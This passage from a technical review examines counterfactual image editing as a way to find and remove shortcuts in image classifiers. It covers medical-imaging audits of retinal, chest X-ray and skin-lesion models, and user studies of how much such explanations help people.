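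The grouped edits are more useful than the overall drop. For a ResNet-50, they showed that "howler monkey" predictions depend on background colour and "dog sled" predictions on the breed of the dogs. Confidence in "dog sled" fell even when the new breed was another popular sled dog. Existing test photographs support the finding about howler monkeys. The evidence for the dogs comes from generated images, so it would be worth testing the classifier on photographs of sleds pulled by different breeds.

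Such a check takes little effort compared with building the generator, and it avoids most doubts about the edit. Schrodi and colleagues did this for eagles, spoons and sandals. Li and Xu's findings about beds and towers would be easy to test the same way.

LANCE can miss shortcuts that are hard to put into words, such as a faint texture. Its generator also adds stereotypes. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender, and changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race. A drop in accuracy after either edit would be hard to attribute to the new word.

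### Retraining on the edited images

Edited images can also help to remove a shortcut. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced a method for this, called CFKD for short. (A "Clever Hans" predictor is a classifier that relies on a shortcut, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language.) The method repeats four steps:

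1. For each training image, generate a counterfactual that the classifier assigns to another class.
2. Ask a teacher, which can be a person or an oracle, whether the edit changed the feature that defines the class. If it did, the image is a true counterfactual. If not, it is a false one.
3. Add the image to the training data. A true counterfactual gets the new label, and a false one keeps the original label.
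4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset.

Suppose nearly all the blond people in the training photographs are women and nearly all the others are men. The classifier learns to use gender to predict hair color. An edit then makes a dark-haired man look like a woman without changing the hair, and the classifier predicts "blond". The teacher marks the edit as false, so the picture is added to the training data with the label "not blond". After enough of these edits, the training data contains many dark-haired women, and the classifier can no longer rely on gender.

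In the 2023 version, a person answers by pressing buttons on a web page. The paper argues that occasional wrong answers do no more harm than wrong labels in ordinary training. This is reasonable for random mistakes, but an oracle that had learned the same shortcut would make systematic ones, such as accepting the dark-haired woman as "blond", and retraining would strengthen the bias. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) keeps the same loop and uses the teacher's feedback to choose among the retrained classifiers.

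Labelling takes a lot of work when there are many images and classifiers. Bender and Morik address this with their disentangled diffusion autoencoder, which edits separate components of a pretrained model's codes. If labels for the concepts are available, the method rotates the codes so that their components line up with the concepts. Otherwise, it uses the directions in which the codes vary most, and a person has to work out what each direction means from the edited images.

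To explain a particular classifier, the program approximates it with a weighted sum of the code, $w^Tz$, whose sign determines the label. For a component with direction $v_k$, it then changes the code by

$$\delta=-\frac{2\,w^Tz}{w^Tv_k}\;v_k.$$

The new score is the old one with its sign reversed, so the approximation's predicted class always flips. If the score is 2 and $w^Tv_k$ is 1, the code moves by 4 units. If $w^Tv_k$ is only 0.1, the code has to move by 40, which may take it far outside the range of realistic images. Changing a component that the classifier hardly uses can therefore flip the prediction, but the resulting image probably won't be realistic.

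Each component changes the same thing in every image, so a human teacher can judge each component once instead of every edit. With 10 components, 5 classifiers and 100 edits for each combination, the teacher makes 10 judgments instead of 5,000. In this version, the program discards true counterfactuals and retrains only on false ones.

Bender and Morik tested the repair on two datasets in which a shortcut matched the label in 98% of the training images. They measured average group accuracy, which gives equal weight to every combination of label and shortcut. On the grey squares, it rose from 51.1% to 91.9%, compared with 78.6% for the best of four repair methods that don't use counterfactual images. On blond hair, with gender as the shortcut, it rose only from 74.3% to 78.3%, and the best alternative reached 77.5%. The squares were an easy case, because the researchers had trained the encoder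 to output the four properties that vary in those images, including the shortcut.

The method also helped a linear classifier built on CLIP's codes, raising its accuracy on blond hair from 55.0% to 72.3%. A simpler repair, deleting the shortcut's component from the code, reached 66.8%. Bender and Morik suggest that CLIP stores the same information in several directions, so deleting one leaves the others, whereas editing the image changes them all.

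Their comparison with other generators is less certain, because the scores seem to depend heavily on the setup. The smooth counterfactual explorer repaired classifiers trained from scratch slightly better. Retraining on DiME's images of the squares removed none of the errors, but in Bender, Kunz and colleagues' study it removed most of them.

### When an edit has no effect

If removing an object such as a pacemaker doesn't change the diagnosis, the classifier may not use the object, or the generator may not have removed it properly. For example, removing a chest drain lowered the most biased classifier's probability of a collapsed lung by only 0.04, although every diseased patient in its training data had a drain. Weng and colleagues report that their edits changed the output of the network that recognises the shortcut by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers but only 0.22 for drains, so many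 of the drain edits were probably incomplete.

Failed edits lower the average measured effect of a shortcut. If removing the shortcut completely would lower the probability by 0.40, but the generator removes it in only one image out of ten, the measured drop is 0.04. An investigator should check with an oracle, or by eye, whether the shortcut is gone, and report the effect for the successful edits separately. Those images may be unusually easy to edit, so their average may not hold for the rest.

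A planted shortcut provides a stronger check. The investigator trains a second classifier on data in which the suspected feature always accompanies the label, as Weng and colleagues did. After confirming on real images that this classifier relies on the feature, the investigator applies the same edits. If the second classifier's output also barely changes, the test can't detect the shortcut, so the original classifier's result isn't evidence that it ignores the feature. If the second classifier's output changes by 0.40 and the original's by 0.01, the original probably relies on the feature much less.

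This check isn't possible for a shortcut that nobody has thought of. A search through a generator's images can find only features that the generator can draw. Li and Xu's method further limits the search to a straight line in the latent space, and LANCE limits it to changes that fit in a caption. If a hospital's scanner leaves a faint pattern that the generator smooths away, none of these searches will find it. Testing the classifier on real scans from another hospital might still reveal the problem, because its accuracy would fall even if nobody knew the cause.

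## Explaining medical imaging classifiers

Early diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the back of the eye, may appear in a photograph only as a few tiny dots. A generator that smooths the picture can erase them, making a diseased eye look healthy for reasons unrelated to the classifier. A faulty edit can also look like disease. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, describe an earlier method that made diseased eyes "healthy" by covering the lesions with artificial-looking blood vessels. Abnormal new vessels are a sign of the most advanced stage of retinopathy, so a viewer could mistake the "healthy" image for one of severe disease.

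Because recognising such changes takes medical training, studies of medical classifiers need doctors to read the edits. Most have had only a few.

### Retinal edits that specialists could not pick out

Ilanchezian and colleagues used 92,745 retinal photographs from 27,926 people. Their classifier separates eyes with moderate or worse ("referable") retinopathy from healthy and mildly affected eyes. They edited the photographs with DVCE, the diffusion method that combines the target classifier's gradient with that of a second classifier trained on adversarial examples. Each edit took about a minute.

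Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tested how realistic the edits were. They looked at sets of three pictures, two real and one edited, all with the same diagnosis, and tried to pick the edited one. They were right 36.3% of the time, and guessing would give 33.3%. If they either recognised an edit or guessed at random, they recognised only about 4% of the edits. The ophthalmologists picked out 90.4% of edits from the earlier method, which doesn't use a diffusion model, and the AI researchers picked out 80.6%, so the task was sensitive enough to expose poor edits. But participants didn't see the photograph that each edit came from, so the test doesn't measure how well the edits preserved the patient's own eye.

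The method did worse on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists spotted the edited images more often than chance for every diagnosis, and spotted 66.7% of the edits towards "normal". In advanced cases, these edits filled holes in the retina with matching texture but did not restore the thickness of its layers.

A realistic picture may still lack clinical meaning, so five ophthalmologists graded 20 real photographs and 20 edited ones for referable retinopathy. Their grades matched the label for 81% of the real photographs and the intended label for 78% of the edits. This is encouraging, but the study was small. If accuracy on real photographs is 81%, the reported confidence interval allows an accuracy of about 64% to 88% on the edits. Ilanchezian and colleagues also included only edits that more than five participants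 in the first study thought were real. On the other hand, the real photographs included a few severe cases, which are easier to grade.

The edits towards disease added signs that ophthalmologists look for, such as small haemorrhages, tiny bulges in the blood vessels and bright deposits. Some of these signs may come from the second classifier. Ilanchezian and colleagues found that the added lesions were hardly noticeable when they used only the target classifier's gradient, but clear when they used only the second classifier's. The second classifier is also less accurate than the target classifier (74% against 81% when both classes count equally). Schrodi and colleagues raised the same doubt about DVCE on everyday photographs. The retinal edits may therefore illustrate retinopathy better than they explain the target classifier.

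The weight on staying close to the original image also affected the result. With a weight of 0.7, 27% of the edits from diseased to healthy failed to flip the label, compared with 14% at 0.5 and 6% at 0.3. At 0.2, the lesions disappeared in most cases, but the pattern of blood vessels changed too. Ilanchezian and colleagues chose 0.5.

### Whether an edit shows disease progressing

Ilanchezian and colleagues write that their edited images illustrate how a patient's eye might have looked if the disease had been more or less advanced. They suggest using these images to show patients the consequences of good or poor blood sugar control.

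The experiments don't support using an edited image to forecast an individual's disease. The classifier learned from photographs labelled with a stage of disease, so it didn't learn how one person's eye changes over time or how blood sugar affects it. An edit shows what the classifier associates with the label, made to resemble the diffusion model's training images.

With a classifier that distinguishes five stages of disease, most edits towards the two most advanced stages added only a couple of scattered haemorrhages, and the classifier gave the intended stage a probability below 0.25. Real eyes at those stages can have large haemorrhages and new blood vessels. Only 480 of the 46,921 photographs in the main training set showed either stage, so the models had few examples to learn from.

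An edit meant to make a diseased eye look healthy can flip the label to "healthy" and still leave a few lesions, because the two-class classifier groups mild retinopathy with healthy eyes. The edited image therefore reflects where someone chose to divide the two classes.

To test a claim about progression, researchers would need repeated scans of the same people. They could then edit each person's first scan and compare the result with the later one. Ilanchezian and colleagues mention BioMedJourney, which comes closer to this by learning from pairs of consecutive chest X-rays of the same patient and a summary of the medical reports.

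A causal model can also support claims about what would happen to a patient, but only if its assumptions are right. For chest X-rays, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues assume that age causes pleural effusion, so making a patient older in the image can add fluid around the lung. Apart from the image, their model contains only age, sex, race and the disease, so it can't show how treating heart failure, a common cause of effusion, would change the scan.

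### Checking chest X-rays against clinical measurements

For some diseases, researchers can check whether an edit changed a sign that doctors already measure. Singla, Eslami and colleagues did this for enlarged hearts and pleural effusion in *Explaining the black-box smoothly* (2023). They trained a classifier on about 198,000 chest X-rays from 51,000 patients and explained it with an extended version of Progressive Exaggeration.

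A GAN with an encoder tends to lose small or unusual details, so they changed the term that compares an X-ray $x$ with its reconstruction $x'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}=\sum_j\frac{\sum_i S_{j,i}(x)\,\lvert x_i-x'_i\rvert}{\sum_i S_{j,i}(x)}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(O(x)\,\|\,O(x')\bigr).$$

Here $i$ runs over the pixels, and $S_{j,i}$ marks the pixels that a segmentation network assigns to region $j$, such as the heart or the lungs. Dividing by the size of the region gives small regions as much weight as large ones. In an image of 256 by 256 pixels, an error of 0.1 across a region of 3,000 pixels adds 0.1 to this loss, compared with 0.005 to the average error over the whole image. The last term compares the outputs of a network $O$ that detects objects such as pacemakers.

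The new loss helped, but many devices still disappeared. After editing, the detector found 52% of the pacemakers again, up from 40% with a plain pixel loss, and 63% of other hardware, up from 32%. The detector is only 80% accurate, so it may have missed some devices that were still there. Losing a pacemaker matters because other classifiers have used pacemakers as a shortcut. If the device vanishes, a viewer can't tell whether the classifier relied on it or the generator failed to draw it. Singla and colleagues report that pacemakers had little effect on their classifier.

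An edit counted as valid only if it changed the classifier's output by more than 0.8. By this standard, 91% of the edits were valid for enlarged hearts, 97% for effusion and 98% for fluid in the lungs. For comparison, a CycleGAN learned to translate between normal and abnormal X-rays without using the classifier. Its images were the most realistic, but only 43 to 57% of them were valid.

Singla and colleagues used the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest, as the clinical check for an enlarged heart. A ratio above 0.5 indicates enlargement. For effusion, they used the corner where the diaphragm meets the chest wall, which is sharp in a healthy person and blunted by fluid. A network scored how healthy this corner looked. Edits towards "enlarged heart" raised the ratio on average, and edits towards "effusion" lowered the corner's score. Edits in the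 opposite directions had the opposite effects, and all four effects were statistically significant.

These measurements are more informative than FID because they show that the edits changed recognised signs of the disease. However, the network that outlined the heart for the ratio also helped train the generator, so the check isn't fully independent, although the training did not directly reward a larger ratio. The edits may also have changed other things that affect the classifier, so widening only the heart would test more directly whether its width matters.

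### What radiologists made of the edits

Singla and colleagues asked 12 radiology residents to review the classifier's decisions about enlarged hearts on six X-rays. For each X-ray, the residents saw the decision alone, then with a heatmap, a CycleGAN video and a video from the new method, in random order. They rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings.

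| Explanation | "I understand the decision" | Changes relate to an enlarged heart | Looks like a chest X-ray | Looks like the same patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.14 | – | – | – |
| Heatmap | 3.31 | – | – | – |
| CycleGAN | 3.24 | 2.83 | 4.55 | 4.51 |
| Singla and colleagues' method | 3.72 | 3.46 | 4.24 | 4.14 |

Only the new method scored significantly higher for understanding than providing no explanation, and its lead over the heatmap was not statistically significant. The residents also chose it most often as the most helpful explanation, but the paper reports inconsistent figures for this: 57% of responses in the text and an average of 0.24 in the results table.

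The residents rated how well they felt they understood the classifier, which may differ from how well they actually understood it. Some of their comments suggest that the two did differ. When given no explanation, residents attributed their understanding to the decision being right, or assumed that the classifier measured the heart as a radiologist would, in 23 of the 72 responses.

Other comments mentioned changes unrelated to heart size, such as the density or contrast of the image. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use these as shortcuts. But 17 responses about their method mentioned such changes, and so did 17 about CycleGAN, which doesn't use the classifier. The changes could therefore come from correlations in the X-rays that both generators learned.

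*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler generator, an autoencoder, to produce a short looping video in which the features behind a positive prediction gradually fade. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) tested these videos on two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience. They reviewed 240 positive predictions, half of them wrong, covering six findings, and rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5. They saw each X-ray once with three kinds of heatmap and once with the video and a heatmap of its changes.

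A good explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones. Compared with the heatmaps, the videos raised confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points, which was statistically significant. Confidence in wrong predictions also rose, by 0.04, but that could easily be chance. The results were best for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. With six findings and two readers, the better result for masses may also be partly chance.

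Individual videos were sometimes more useful than these averages suggest. In some, an implanted port (a device for giving drugs) shrank as the classifier's prediction of a mass weakened, which showed that the classifier had mistaken the port for a mass. The videos also led one radiologist to suspect that the classifier was using chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs.

*Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals* (2025) extends the method to CT scans, where the edit has to change many slices of the body together. In one example, the fluid around the lung shrank across a series of slices as the classifier's confidence in effusion fell.

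### Dermatologists audit five skin-lesion classifiers

Instead of asking doctors whether an explanation helped, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, asked them to describe what had changed. The published version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). They studied five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it:

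- DeepDerm, a copy of a well-known academic classifier, trained on the original data
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps
- a smaller version of the classifier that won a 2020 melanoma competition

The audit used 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate generator, based on Progressive Exaggeration, for each classifier on each kind of image. Training each one took between a week and a month.

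They changed the discriminator so that it judges only whether a picture looks real. In the original method, a picture must also look typical of the requested classifier output, which can lead the generator to add features that the classifier ignores. For example, if photographs of malignant lesions often include a ruler, the generator may add one. The new discriminator gives the generator less reason to make such irrelevant changes.

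The generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. Dermatologists compared these versions with each other rather than with the original photograph, so flaws that the generator adds to every picture could cancel out.

Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, first rejected images with visible artefacts. This left 192 photographs, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers. The dermatologists viewed the pairs in random order without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they could see. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into a list to use for the remaining pairs. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would take each dermatologist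 about 24 hours.

The table shows some of the attributes DeGrave and colleagues found. They compared each one with the medical literature and the opinion of two dermatologists.

| Attribute | Use in diagnosing melanoma | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | established sign | more malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | established sign | usually more malignant |
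| Blue-white veil over the lesion | established sign | more malignant for some, especially the competition classifier |
| Pinker surrounding skin | none established | more benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | none established | usually more benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant on clinical ones |
| More textured surrounding skin | none established | more benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
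| Darker surrounding skin | none established | more malignant on clinical images |

Darkness of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. ModelDerm responded to it in the wrong direction on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. Some attributes in the lower half of the table are hard to classify as sound or unsound. Hair, for instance, may indicate where on the body the lesion is. Pinkness is more clearly an unwanted influence, since it can come from the lighting or the camera's colour settings. In *More than skin deep* (2024), an article about the study from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave calls this kind of dependence a spurious association.

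DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the finding about pinkness without using a generator, by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and running the classifiers again. As the edits had suggested, a pinker tint made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. This is strong evidence that the edits had revealed a real weakness, but it covers only one attribute. They had no equally reliable way to add or remove a pigment pattern.

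A generator can still change two correlated features together, so DeGrave and colleagues go too far when they conclude that every attribute that differs within a pair affects the classifier. For example, they can't tell whether the surrounding skin looks darker because of a change in skin tone or dimmer lighting. Either would be worrying, since cameras often reproduce dark skin poorly. The competition classifier, which had trained only on light skin, showed this darkening most often.

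The frequency of an attribute's changes is also a poor measure of how strongly it affects the classifier. It depends on how many photographs the attribute applies to, which changes the generator makes easily, and what a dermatologist notices. A classifier may respond strongly to something that neither reader could see or describe.

Using the same signs as dermatologists didn't guarantee accuracy either. Scanoma's judgements agreed best with the dermatologists' choices of which picture looked more malignant, but other classifiers made better predictions. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on a separate set of 282 photographs with more varied skin tones.

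### An expert panel names the attributes

Dermatologists already knew many of the signs that these classifiers should use. But some medical classifiers predict things that doctors can't see in an image, such as a person's blood sugar from a photograph of the eye. An unfamiliar attribute used by one of these classifiers might be either a flaw in the classifier or a medical sign that doctors hadn't discovered.

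Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to eight classifiers that used photographs of the outside of the eye, retinal photographs or chest X-rays. StylEx found the attributes that most affected each classifier. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then watched animations of each attribute and discussed what it showed and why it might help with the prediction.

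| What the classifier predicts | Change that raised its output | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | spokes in the lens | known sign |
| Smoking | wider retinal veins | known association |
| High blood pressure | narrower retinal arteries | known association |
| Low haemoglobin | thicker, denser eyeliner | confounding by sex and age |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | darker image | possibly confounding by the type of X-ray |
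| High blood sugar over recent months | paler edge of the eyelid | possible change in the eyelid's oil glands |

The known signs help check the method. For example, doctors can see cataract spokes, and a classifier that detects cataracts ought to use them.

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is commonly low in women of reproductive age, and adding eyeliner also raised the classifier's estimate that the person was female. Eyeliner itself can't lower haemoglobin. Lang and colleagues say developers would have to deal with this confounding before considering such a classifier for use.

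The darker chest X-rays may come from portable machines, which hospital staff often use for patients too ill to stand. The exposure of portable X-rays varies more. The paper describes the darker images as overexposed in one passage and underexposed in another. One remedy would be to train separate classifiers for portable and standard X-rays.

One possible discovery is the pale eyelid margin. Disease of the eyelid's oil glands is more common in people with diabetes, so the panel suggested that the classifier might be detecting early signs of it. Testing this hypothesis would require examining those glands in people with and without high blood sugar. Lang and colleagues warn against using the feature on its own for screening.

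The associations for some attributes are hard to interpret. A pale ring around the cornea is more common in older people, and blood sugar tends to rise with age, yet a thicker ring lowered the predicted blood sugar. The panel thought this was because the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remain tend to be healthier.

For a classifier that predicts race from chest X-rays, a higher collarbone position lowered the predicted probability that the patient was Black. A higher position is typical of portable X-rays taken in bed, which the panel expected to be more common among Black patients because of their higher hospitalisation rates. That would have produced the opposite effect. The panel then noted that portable X-rays in this dataset came disproportionately from White patients, which is consistent with the result.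 A knowledgeable panel can probably find a plausible explanation for many associations, so its interpretations need testing on new data. The panel also warned against treating associations with race as biological, since they can reflect differences in environment or access to care.

In some cases the experts could see a change but couldn't explain it. Lang and colleagues also note that StyleGAN works best on standardised images. It can work less well on clinical photographs of skin, where the background, angle and lighting vary.

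### Edits made from real scans

Any generator can add patterns of its own. Two methods avoid this by taking material for the edit from other patients' scans.

*MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) creates counterfactual images for classifiers of heart MRI scans. A segmentation network first outlines the cavities of the left and right ventricles and the muscle around the left one. Suppose a classifier predicts high blood pressure from a patient's scan. The user selects scans with the opposite prediction and chooses a part, such as the muscle, which the program swaps into the patient's scan. The user can then see whether this swap alone flips the prediction. Doctors expect high blood pressure to thicken this muscle, so the user can check whether the classifier responds to thickness in the expected way.

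Two medical experts found the tool useful for this kind of reasoning but doubted that all the combined hearts were possible. The parts of a heart depend on each other, so a thick muscle from one patient may not fit another patient's ventricle. The mismatch itself could then change the prediction.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes a method for scans that a classifier has labelled healthy. It works as follows:

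1. For each training image labelled as diseased, a program covers different parts and reruns the classifier to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for that label. A stricter version also requires that covering those pixels changes the label.
2. Given a new "healthy" scan, the program finds the most similar diseased image and collects the brightness values of its important pixels.
3. It marks a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the place where those pixels lie in the diseased image or where the user chooses.
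4. It moves the values inside the rectangle step by step towards the collected ones. If the label doesn't flip, it tries a larger rectangle.
5. Once the label flips, it can smooth the edges of the edit.

With the stricter set of pixels, the method flipped the classifier's prediction for 85% of 560 brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67% of 277 skin images within 0.48. The comparison methods were *GANterfactual*, a GAN method that its developers tested with lay users, and MoPaDi, a diffusion tool for cancer tissue presented in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*. Both usually had to change the image more, but on the skin images they reached higher flip rates when larger changes were allowed.

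The paper states that its edits are for auditing a classifier and don't simulate disease. A small grey rectangle that changes a brain scan's label to "tumour" may look nothing like a tumour, and the edits are meant to reveal such responses. But the label may change because the edited image is unlike any the classifier was trained on, a problem Chang and colleagues warned about when parts of a photograph are covered. The algorithm as written also smooths the edit after its last check of the label, so an investigator should run the classifier again on the final image. The method has not yet been tested with clinicians.

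### What clinical use would require

None of these studies documents the use of counterfactual images in patient care, although anyone could download the two skin apps whose classifiers DeGrave and colleagues audited. Lang and colleagues say their workflow is for studying models and datasets, because it may not reliably explain a prediction for an individual. Ilanchezian and colleagues say speed is an obstacle to using their edits in a busy clinic.

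For now, it is more realistic to use these edits to audit a classifier before its release. Specialists can review many edits, discard the faulty ones and test what they find on real images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with colour. Editing can also supply cases that are rare in a hospital's data. RadEdit, a diffusion editor for medical images, uses masks to mark which regions may change and which must stay the same. It can be used to stress-test a model, for example by removing a disease while leaving a medical device in place.

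Showing a doctor an edit beside a patient's own scan would require much more. The generator would have to preserve medical devices and other findings, and work at full resolution on images from the hospital's own scanners. Singla and colleagues' X-rays were only 256 pixels wide, and Ilanchezian and colleagues' retinal photographs were 224. The program should also withhold the explanation if the classifier scores the generator's unedited copy of the scan differently from the scan itself.

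The review *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* adds that clinical counterfactuals must be physiologically plausible and faithful to the model. These requirements can conflict. For example, a filter that allowed only plausible signs of low haemoglobin would have hidden the classifier's response to eyeliner.

The most important missing evidence is a trial that tests whether doctors make better diagnoses with the edits than without them. It should include many cases in which the classifier is wrong, because a convincing explanation could lead a doctor to accept a wrong prediction. In the study with two radiologists, the videos did not make them significantly more sceptical of the classifier's mistakes. The trial should also compare the edits with a simple heatmap and with the prediction alone, and measure how much extra time the edits take.

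## Testing whether counterfactual images help people

Most papers on counterfactual explanations don't test them on people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 127 such papers, in which fewer than a third included any test with users and about 7% used one to compare algorithms. The user studies also measure different things. Someone may like an explanation, or recognise what an edit changed, and still be unable to predict the classifier's decisions or spot its biases.

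### Liking an explanation

Some of the most favourable results come from *GANterfactual*, which explains a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its generator is a CycleGAN with an extra penalty for edits that don't flip the classifier's decision. With the penalty, 94.7% of edits flipped it, compared with 37.8% without. The study analysed answers from 118 people, only eight of whom had any experience in health care. Each person saw counterfactuals or one of two kinds of heatmap: LIME, which highlights whole patches, or LRP, which colours individual pixels.

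The counterfactual group was more satisfied with its explanations than either heatmap group, by 0.64 to 0.70 standard deviations. It also trusted the system more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group. But the LIME group was much worse at predicting what the classifier would do, so its trust may not have been justified. Singla and colleagues' study of radiology residents raised a similar doubt about self-reported understanding.

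In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) let people make the edits themselves. Their 24 participants, with varying experience of machine learning and birdwatching, used mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. In one version, six menus each changed one part of the bird, such as a wing from red to blue, and the prediction and explanation updated to match. Each menu had two options, giving 64 possible birds.

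Twelve participants found this overwhelming, but 20 found it useful for exploring how the model worked. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one part at a time and reset it before trying the next. On average, they preferred a simpler feature that named whichever part of the bird they pointed at. Their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions.

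The participants had only about two minutes with each explanation, and the study did not check whether they learned anything true about a working classifier. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing one edit at a time and limiting the choices. They also warn that people might keep editing until the explanation fits what they already believe.

### Whether automatic scores match people's judgements

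If automatic scores predicted people's ratings, researchers could skip many user studies. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using tabular data rather than images. In the study, 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, each shown as a table of original and changed values, for qualities such as plausibility and satisfaction.

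The researchers compared the average ratings with seven metrics, including the number of changed features and the distance from the original. Six had correlations with the ratings between -0.1 and 0.1. The other, the trust score, compares a counterfactual's distance from training examples of its predicted class with its distance from those of other classes. Its correlation was 0.31, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings. Combining metrics did not help much. Even the best of five kinds of prediction model did worse, on average, than always guessing the mean rating.

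The results also varied between datasets. The diversity of the changed features correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. The rating scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't say whether the analysis reversed it, so it is unclear which correlation means that people liked diversity. The correlations are weak either way. With at most 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations within each dataset. It did not test FID, LPIPS or COUT, so it gives a reason to doubt image scores but doesn't show that they fail.

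Delaney and colleagues asked people to make their own counterfactual images. They gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had mislabelled. The students saw the wrong label and the right one, then used a drawing tool to change the digit so that the classifier would label it correctly. The researchers told half of them to make the smallest possible changes. They then compared the students' edits with those from four algorithms, including Wachter and colleagues' search, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method and REVISE.

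The students changed more of the image than every algorithm except REVISE, even when they were trying to change as little as possible. Their edited images also looked more like typical members of the target class. The classifier's average confidence in the right digit was 0.94 for the students' edited images, 0.59 to 0.66 for three of the algorithms and 0.33 for REVISE. A pilot with five people and 30 doodles gave similar results. When the classifier had labelled a helicopter "mushroom", people added rotor blades, while the algorithms made changes that were hard to see.

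Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals that resemble a typical example of the class. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because the students never rated the algorithms' edits. The students also couldn't know what the classifier responded to, so they drew what they thought a good 5 looks like. If the classifier had misread a 5 because of a stray dot, an accurate counterfactual might remove only the dot, and few people would guess that edit. The researchers also averaged all the students' versions of each digit before comparing them with the algorithms' edits, which probably made the human edits look more typical.

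The study does suggest that an edit that barely crosses the decision boundary can look unfinished to a viewer. GANterfactual's developers trained it to make strong edits that non-experts could understand, although they expect experts might find them exaggerated.

### Recognising an edit and predicting the classifier

In StylEx's matching study, people reliably recognised most of its edits. But Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues consider such tasks too simple to measure what people learn about a model from an explanation (*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, 2022).

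Predicting the classifier's decisions is more demanding. GANterfactual's participants predicted them for 12 X-rays. The classifier had got half of these wrong, so knowing the correct diagnosis was not enough to predict its answers. Participants first gave their own diagnosis, because people in a pilot study had tended to project their own reasoning onto the classifier. They then predicted the classifier's answer, using a slider that blended the X-ray into its counterfactual or heatmap. After each prediction, they learned what the classifier had decided.

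The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's decisions far more accurately than the LRP group (by 1.47 standard deviations) and the LIME group (by 1.55). But the slider may have revealed the answer. GANterfactual edits an X-ray towards the opposite class, so if the lungs become clearer, the classifier probably labelled the original "pneumonia". A participant could work this out without knowing how the classifier would treat a new X-ray. The heatmaps showed where to look but not which class the classifier chose. Hiding the explanations during the predictions would have made the comparison fairer.

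Afterwards, participants described what they thought the AI based its predictions on. The counterfactual group mentioned the cloudiness of the lungs more often, and scored 0.85 standard deviations above the LRP group and 0.66 above the LIME group. This result is harder to attribute to the slider. It assumes that the classifier used cloudiness, which it probably did, since its training labels were based on it.

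The *GANterfactual* study had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether the counterfactuals helped participants or the heatmaps hindered them. The paper also notes that the advantage of counterfactuals may be specific to tasks that depend on texture, where knowing a feature's location is not enough.

*CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) scores people's predictions about a classifier with two percentages, which separate understanding from blind trust. The first is the share of the classifier's correct decisions that a person expects to be correct, and the second is the share of its mistakes that the person expects to be mistakes. Someone who trusts every decision scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

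Akula and colleagues' explanations name concepts to add or remove, such as stripes that would turn a dog into a thylacine (an extinct striped marsupial), and a dialogue system chooses which to show. They report better results than with heatmaps or pixel-level counterfactuals. Delaney and colleagues criticise the tests of CoCoX, a related method. One of those tests divided 20 experts among ten conditions, with two in each.

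### Finding the classifier's biases

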